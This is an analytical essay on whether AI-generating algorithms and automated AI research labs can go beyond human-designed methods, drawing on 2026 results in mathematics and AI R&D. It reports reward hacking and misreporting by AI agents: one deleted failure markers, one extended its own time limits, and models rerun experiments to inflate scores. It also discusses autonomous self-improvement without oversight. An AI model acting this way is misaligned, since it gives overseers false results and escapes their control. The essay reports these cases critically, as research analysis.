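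Evidence from models' internal activity is mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. They trained simple classifiers to detect errors in a solution from the model's internal activity, and these worked no better at the end than at the beginning. They conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it reasoned. However, the earliest version they examined had already been trained for 200 steps, and the test covered only a few kinds of arithmetic mistake. The model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, also rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, which does not fit the idea that training narrows a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast,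 reports 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. Ordinary reinforcement learning does seem to improve mostly reliability, at least in the small open models that outsiders can study. The claim that it can never add anything more is much weaker. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a common family of methods makes no progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. But a model that always fails one problem may succeed at easier ones, and practice on those may bring the harder problem within reach. The walker in POET that learned to stand up progressed in a similar way. A good generator of tasks would supply the easier problems, so the environments pillar may remedy the limit that Yue and colleagues found.

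### Go without human games

Go is the best precedent for learning without human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and only the rules, learned entirely from games against itself, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. In Go, human data was therefore a shortcut in the sense that Clune's defenders need, because a search without it reached the same level and then passed it.

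Go also makes this unusually easy. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate any number of games without error and determine with certainty who won each one. The difficulty adjusts automatically, because a learner playing a copy of itself always faces an opponent of about its own strength. A player also has at most 361 points on which to place a stone.

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and may write thousands of tokens before its answer is scored. Yue and colleagues point out that a model that started with random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible answers likely, but they suggest that it also limits exploration. The model rarely produces text that its pretraining makes unlikely, and when it does, the result is usually nonsense. AlphaGo Zero could explore strange moves because every sequence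 of legal moves is still a valid game of Go.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue that AI in general will develop as Go programs did. They think high-quality human data is running out, and that a system that imitates people can't discover what people don't yet know. They expect future agents to learn mostly from what happens when they act. Such agents would keep learning over months or years instead of treating each conversation separately, and would act through computers and instruments as well as text. They would also plan in whatever way works best, which need not resemble human reasoning.

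People now often judge an AI's answer before anyone has acted on it, so the system can't learn that an idea its judges disliked would have worked. Silver and Sutton's main proposal is to base reward on measured results instead. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, while the user chooses the goal.

This is close to Clune's picture of learning without human examples, though it relies more on the real world than on invented ones. It also fits Sutton's objection that language models only imitate. The real world can supply surprises that no simulator contains, but learning from it is much slower than learning from simulated games, and a result may take years to arrive. A measurement such as heart rate also captures only part of a person's health. The essay is a forecast with few experiments behind it, and its strongest examples come from games and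 mathematics, where computers can check the results.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics has since provided much stronger evidence. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. On October 6 it released solutions to 372 more problems, out of about 4,000 it had put to its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The company counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

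*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), calls the best AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". It reports that within a few months AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of such problems. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples, where a fast search helps, made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's October release.

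Solving an open problem doesn't always require going beyond what people know. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list. Some open problems are merely neglected, but generations of mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

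Even if the models only recombine human ideas, that is little evidence that their work falls short of mathematicians' work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as could be. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and he says that mathematicians also apply a few tricks again and again. Ideas have also passed from models to humans. A week after OpenAI's result on unit distances, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

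These results show that a model that learned from human writing can produce knowledge that people did not have, whichever side is right about pass@k. If the pretrained models could already have found the proofs in a realistic number of attempts, imitation of human text leads further than its critics thought. If they couldn't, later training or the search for each proof added something. The idea of a fixed ceiling would be meaningless if it counted proofs that a pretrained model would need a trillion trillion attempts to find, since Yue and colleagues themselves note that random typing would eventually succeed too.

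The results are much weaker evidence about tasks that models generate. The problems came from mathematicians, and OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, with short summaries of the model's attempts. Outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from pretraining, practice on human problems, practice on problems the models invented, or long searches on each question. The results are mixed evidence for Clune's thesis. Consistent with the shortcut reply, starting from human data has not kept AI at the human level. But systems built along the manual path passed that level without a known AI-GA, which removes one reason for thinking that an AI-GA would be necessary.

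### Where no program can check the answer

Mathematics resembles Go in that a computer can often confirm a result that people could not find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can test any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a laptop can check a candidate in moments.

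The usual checker for proofs is Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, but people still have to confirm that the statements in Lean match the original problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42 percent of OpenAI's solutions had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for new mathematics. The withdrawals show how much a field depends on experts who can find mistakes, and in most fields experts take longer to agree than mathematicians do.

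Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that models can learn this way in history, management or politics, where a wrong answer can seem plausible for decades. Skills may carry over between subjects, as when Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by practising on code, but a computer can check the answers in both of those. A developer could use another model as the judge, but then the system learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly, whether or not they are right. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments earned a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect its failures, and a persuasive but wrong essay would be harder to catch.

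An AI-GA would face this problem even if it worked only on mathematics. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving, so a system could generate true but useless theorems forever. Mathematicians chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis and Erdős's problems because they expected the answers to lead to further results. Absolute Zero rewards its model for generating exercises that it can just about solve, with no measure of whether they are worth solving.

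## Whether AI systems that do AI research count as AI-generating algorithms

Deciding which problems are worth solving is also a part of AI research that people still do. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge the results. In his 2019 paper, Clune contrasts people who invent and combine the parts of an AI with an algorithm that learns those parts. He says little there about language models, which came from the manual path, taking over the inventing and combining.

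### Three imagined laboratories

In an *assisted* laboratory, language-model agents propose changes to the architecture, optimizer and training data, then code and test them. People read the results and choose which changes go into the next model.

In an *autonomous* laboratory, people supply the first model, the computers and a goal, and then leave. AI agents design, train and test a successor. If the successor does better than the agents, it takes over their work.

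An *evolutionary* laboratory starts with simple programs that copy themselves in a simulated world and evolve through variation and selection, without a language model. People write the rules of that world but not the programs that live in it.

How well each laboratory fits Clune's definition of an AI-GA depends on how strictly one takes its words "learns" and "designed by hand".

| | Assisted | Autonomous | Evolutionary |
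|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new designs | Agents | Agents | Random variation |
| What selects among them | People | Agents and their tests | Survival in the simulated world |
| What people supply | A pretrained model, goals and judgement | The first pretrained model and a goal | The rules of the world |
| AI-GA on a strict reading | No | No | Yes |
| AI-GA on a broad reading | No | Yes | Yes |

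The assisted laboratory does not count as an AI-generating algorithm on either reading, because people choose the direction of its research. But if they approve nearly everything the agents recommend, their approval may be a formality. One could test this by replacing them with a simple rule, such as always taking the change with the best test score. If the next few models turned out just as good, the laboratory would already be effectively autonomous.

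### The strict and the broad reading

A strict reader would say that the autonomous laboratory designs its successors rather than learning them. An agent that reads twenty papers and writes a new optimizer is doing the work of a human researcher, not of an outer loop. On this reading, Phase One and Phase Two of the manual path would continue as before, with AI systems among the researchers.

Some of Clune's arguments also fit the strict reading. He expected AI-GAs to produce a wider range of minds because the manual path is limited by "our imagination, scientific understanding, and creativity". Agents that learned from human writing start with much the same limits. Evolution is also not a precedent for engineering research in a laboratory.

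Someone who reads Clune's definition broadly can reply that it does not specify where new designs must come from. Clune notes that many algorithms besides evolution could serve as the outer loop. The autonomous laboratory trains each successor, tests it, and keeps or discards it, so it is an outer loop in which the proposed changes are unusually well informed. It could also work on all three pillars at once, which no existing AI-GA project does. Clune included machine learning among the subjects that agents might learn in generated worlds, so his proposal allowed for an AI-GA that produces AI researchers. He also described invention as a search of the same general kind. Radar research, for example, led to the microwave oven, although the early researchers were not trying to heat food.

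Clune now prefers the broad reading, since he treats AI-GAs as another name for self-improving AI. The broad reading fits the wording of his definition better, but the strict reading fits his reasons for expecting AI-GAs to win. The autonomous laboratory should probably count as an AI-GA, but its success would owe little to the arguments of 2019. The statistician I. J. Good had predicted something like it in 1965, when he wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Anyone who expects AI to do every human job eventually must expect it to do AI research, whatever they think of learned architectures.

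The two readings differ over whether progress comes mainly from design or from selection, which researchers could measure. Suppose agents in the autonomous laboratory propose 1,000 changes. If the average change makes the model slightly worse, and all the progress comes from ten that survive testing, the laboratory works much like an evolutionary search. If the average change already brings most of the improvement, the agents are good engineers and the tests merely confirm it. Human research may be closer to a search than the name "manual path" suggests, because most changes people propose to the transformer fail independent tests.

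### Papers written by an AI

The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues, including Clune, introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to automate a whole research project. The system started with a small working experiment that people had written, such as training a tiny language model. A language model proposed ideas, searched the literature to see whether they were new, edited the code, ran the experiments and wrote a paper about the results. Each paper cost about $15. Another part of the system reviewed the papers using a conference's guidelines and rated some good enough to accept.

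An automatic reviewer's judgment is weak evidence of quality, especially when the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author. Someone also needs to watch such experiments. When some runs exceeded a time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

A second version, from 2025, no longer needed a human-written starting experiment and explored several lines of work as branches of a tree. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

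The accepted paper reported that an idea for training networks had not worked, which suited a workshop on negative results. People had also picked the three submissions from a larger set, and workshops accept far more papers than the main conference does. The experiment showed that an AI could produce a modest paper that passes as human work. An autonomous laboratory needs ideas that improve the next model, and a reviewer's score does not measure whether an idea will do that.

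### Testing whether agents can invent a method

Epoch AI built a more direct test, InnovationEval, which compares an agent's invention with a recent human one. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The test used two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each was asked to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

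On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from methods it already knew. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and the transcripts show that they knew the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a technique has no effect and scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the baseline. People in an assisted laboratory can catch this, though checking takes time. In an autonomous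 laboratory, the agents that pick the successor might inflate results in the same way, so the laboratory could adopt one false improvement after another.

Newer models did better, though their training data probably included SDPO. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. In another run, Fable 5 had the paper's text and still did not match the original. Implementing ideas therefore seems to be a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

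This is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not reliably replace researchers on a project of this kind, but weaker evidence that they were far below the typical researcher. That is because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many capable people with the same 3,000 hours would also have failed to invent something as good. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same task and budget and count their failures. The results also come from a single invention.

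In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that lacked a ready-made score and that people had investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) traces the rejected papers to CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, and notes that its members had recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the outcome harder to explain away. The original researchers may have preferred their own approach, but they were also the people most likely to notice a subtle mistake.

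The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Agents have become good at these tasks. An autonomous laboratory could make a lot of progress through such tasks, because "train a model that predicts text better" is a goal that is easy to verify. It would have trouble deciding whether a surprising result is worth a year of follow-up, or whether a test still measures anything useful.

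### The record of pretraining loss

While agents were failing these tests, the models themselves were improving faster than before. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's pretrained models predict text. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the techniques in modern AI, though they may look separate, use what a network learns from one simple process, prediction on a very large body of data.

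His measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true next token, so lower is better. The Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in November 2026 that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a set of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. That corresponds to a typical probability of 0.40 for the true token. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or a probability of 0.47. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

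The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the model and its data, would have predicted a slowdown.

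The measurements do not show who or what caused the change. Pachocki recommends perplexity partly because it works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). For the same reason, perplexity can't separate AI's contribution from people's. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which the published graph omits. Without that, an outsider can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

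OpenAI credits its agents with some of the work. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, and that the success rate of agents working alone on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Neither fact shows how much higher the loss would have been without the agents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries about training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

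The faster fall may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the company's president described its early 2026 model as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the human research that had piled up, and then used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation unless another proves better.

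The shape of the curve fits this account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If a company removed an obstacle, one would expect a long plateau followed by a steep fall. Mowshowitz also mentions the small amount of test data and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement but cannot rule it out.

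Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability to GPT-4o's 127, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Optimizing for loss alone would therefore have given an autonomous laboratory no reason to build o3.

If agents do take over pretraining research, past progress suggests they would gain the most from improving data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly recipes and yearly data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes (architectures, optimizers and settings) made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data is the area nearest to Clune's environments pillar, although people improved it by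 collecting and filtering text, not by generating worlds. The experiments used very little compute, and the relative gains may differ in large models.

### How much AI has sped up the research

METR tried to directly measure AI's contribution to R&D at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

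The capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally to the discovery of better methods, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Computing for training runs also contributes to capabilities and has not sped up in the same way. She therefore estimates that doubling overall progress requires discoveries to come two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about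 ten because the easy discoveries go first. Anthropic's staff report a figure of about twelve, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra works at METR but had no access to the removed evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this AI deserves credit for. He uses a model in which progress in software grows as

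$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is computing for experiments. Ten times the labour alone makes progress 3.5 times as fast. But a company whose researchers can suddenly test ten times as many ideas has every reason to buy more computing for them, and if $C$ also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. The extra computing then accounts for nearly half of the gain. By Tadepalli's estimate, including it lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. One could argue that AI deserves some credit for the purchase too, since it made the extra computing useful.

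nostalgebraist raises a more basic doubt in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have helped much. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, and theirs may have been the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

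If large-scale reasoning training caused a single jump, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new pace or slow down, whereas it should keep accelerating if better agents speed up the research that produces better agents. A few more generations of models would help show which explanation is right, unless computing for experiments grew so fast that it hid the difference.

These estimates are compatible with agents' failure on the tests of invention, because agents can greatly speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas and reject the bad results. The evidence therefore indicates that the leading companies run assisted laboratories, in which people do a shrinking share of the work. How far they are from autonomous laboratories depends on whether the agents' judgement improves as quickly as their engineering has, which none of the measurements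 so far can show.

### What full automation would show

An autonomous laboratory that kept producing better models would clearly support the trend claim as Clune's company now puts it, that AI-driven processes replace hand-designed methods. Whether it supported the 2019 version would depend on what the laboratory's AI agents built. If they found that learned optimizers and evolved architectures beat anything they could write themselves, that would be excellent evidence for the 2019 version, because the agents would have no human pride in hand-written methods. If they kept writing transformers and variants of AdamW, AI would have taken over the design work from people, but the methods would still be designed rather than learned or evolved.

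Such a laboratory would provide almost no evidence about whether an AI-GA can start from nothing, because people wrote the text and designed the architecture that made the first agents possible. Even if the agents later replaced every part of that architecture, they would have needed a hand-designed system to do it. Only something much closer to the evolutionary laboratory could test Clune's idea that a simple algorithm in a virtual world is enough.

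The order of events matters for the speed claim. If a hand-built system is already general AI when it takes over research, the manual path came first. But agents might become excellent at AI research while still lacking many human abilities. The mathematical results of 2026 show how uneven models' abilities can be. If such agents ran an autonomous laboratory that then produced general AI, an AI-GA would have come first under a broad definition of the term. Under a strict one, the manual path would have, since its methods had never changed.

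There may also be no clear moment when people stop contributing. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Yearly ratings like these would be more informative than an announcement that research is now automatic. The tasks would also need to be weighted by importance, because a laboratory that automates 59 tasks but leaves people to choose among the results may be much closer to the assisted kind than the count suggests.

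Both sides could agree on a test before the outcome is known, so that a defender could not wait for the result and then pick the reading of the speed claim that fits it. They might say that a laboratory becomes autonomous once people can stop choosing which changes to adopt without slowing its progress. General AI would then count for the broad version of the claim if it arrived after that point, and against it if it arrived earlier.

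Companies may also decide never to run the experiment. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because too much about the alignment of models remains uncertain. If laboratories keep people in charge for safety, the absence of an autonomous laboratory would not be evidence that one couldn't work. But people could oversee the work without designing the systems, by checking each successor for danger and otherwise leaving the choices to the agents. On the broad reading, that laboratory would still be an AI-GA.
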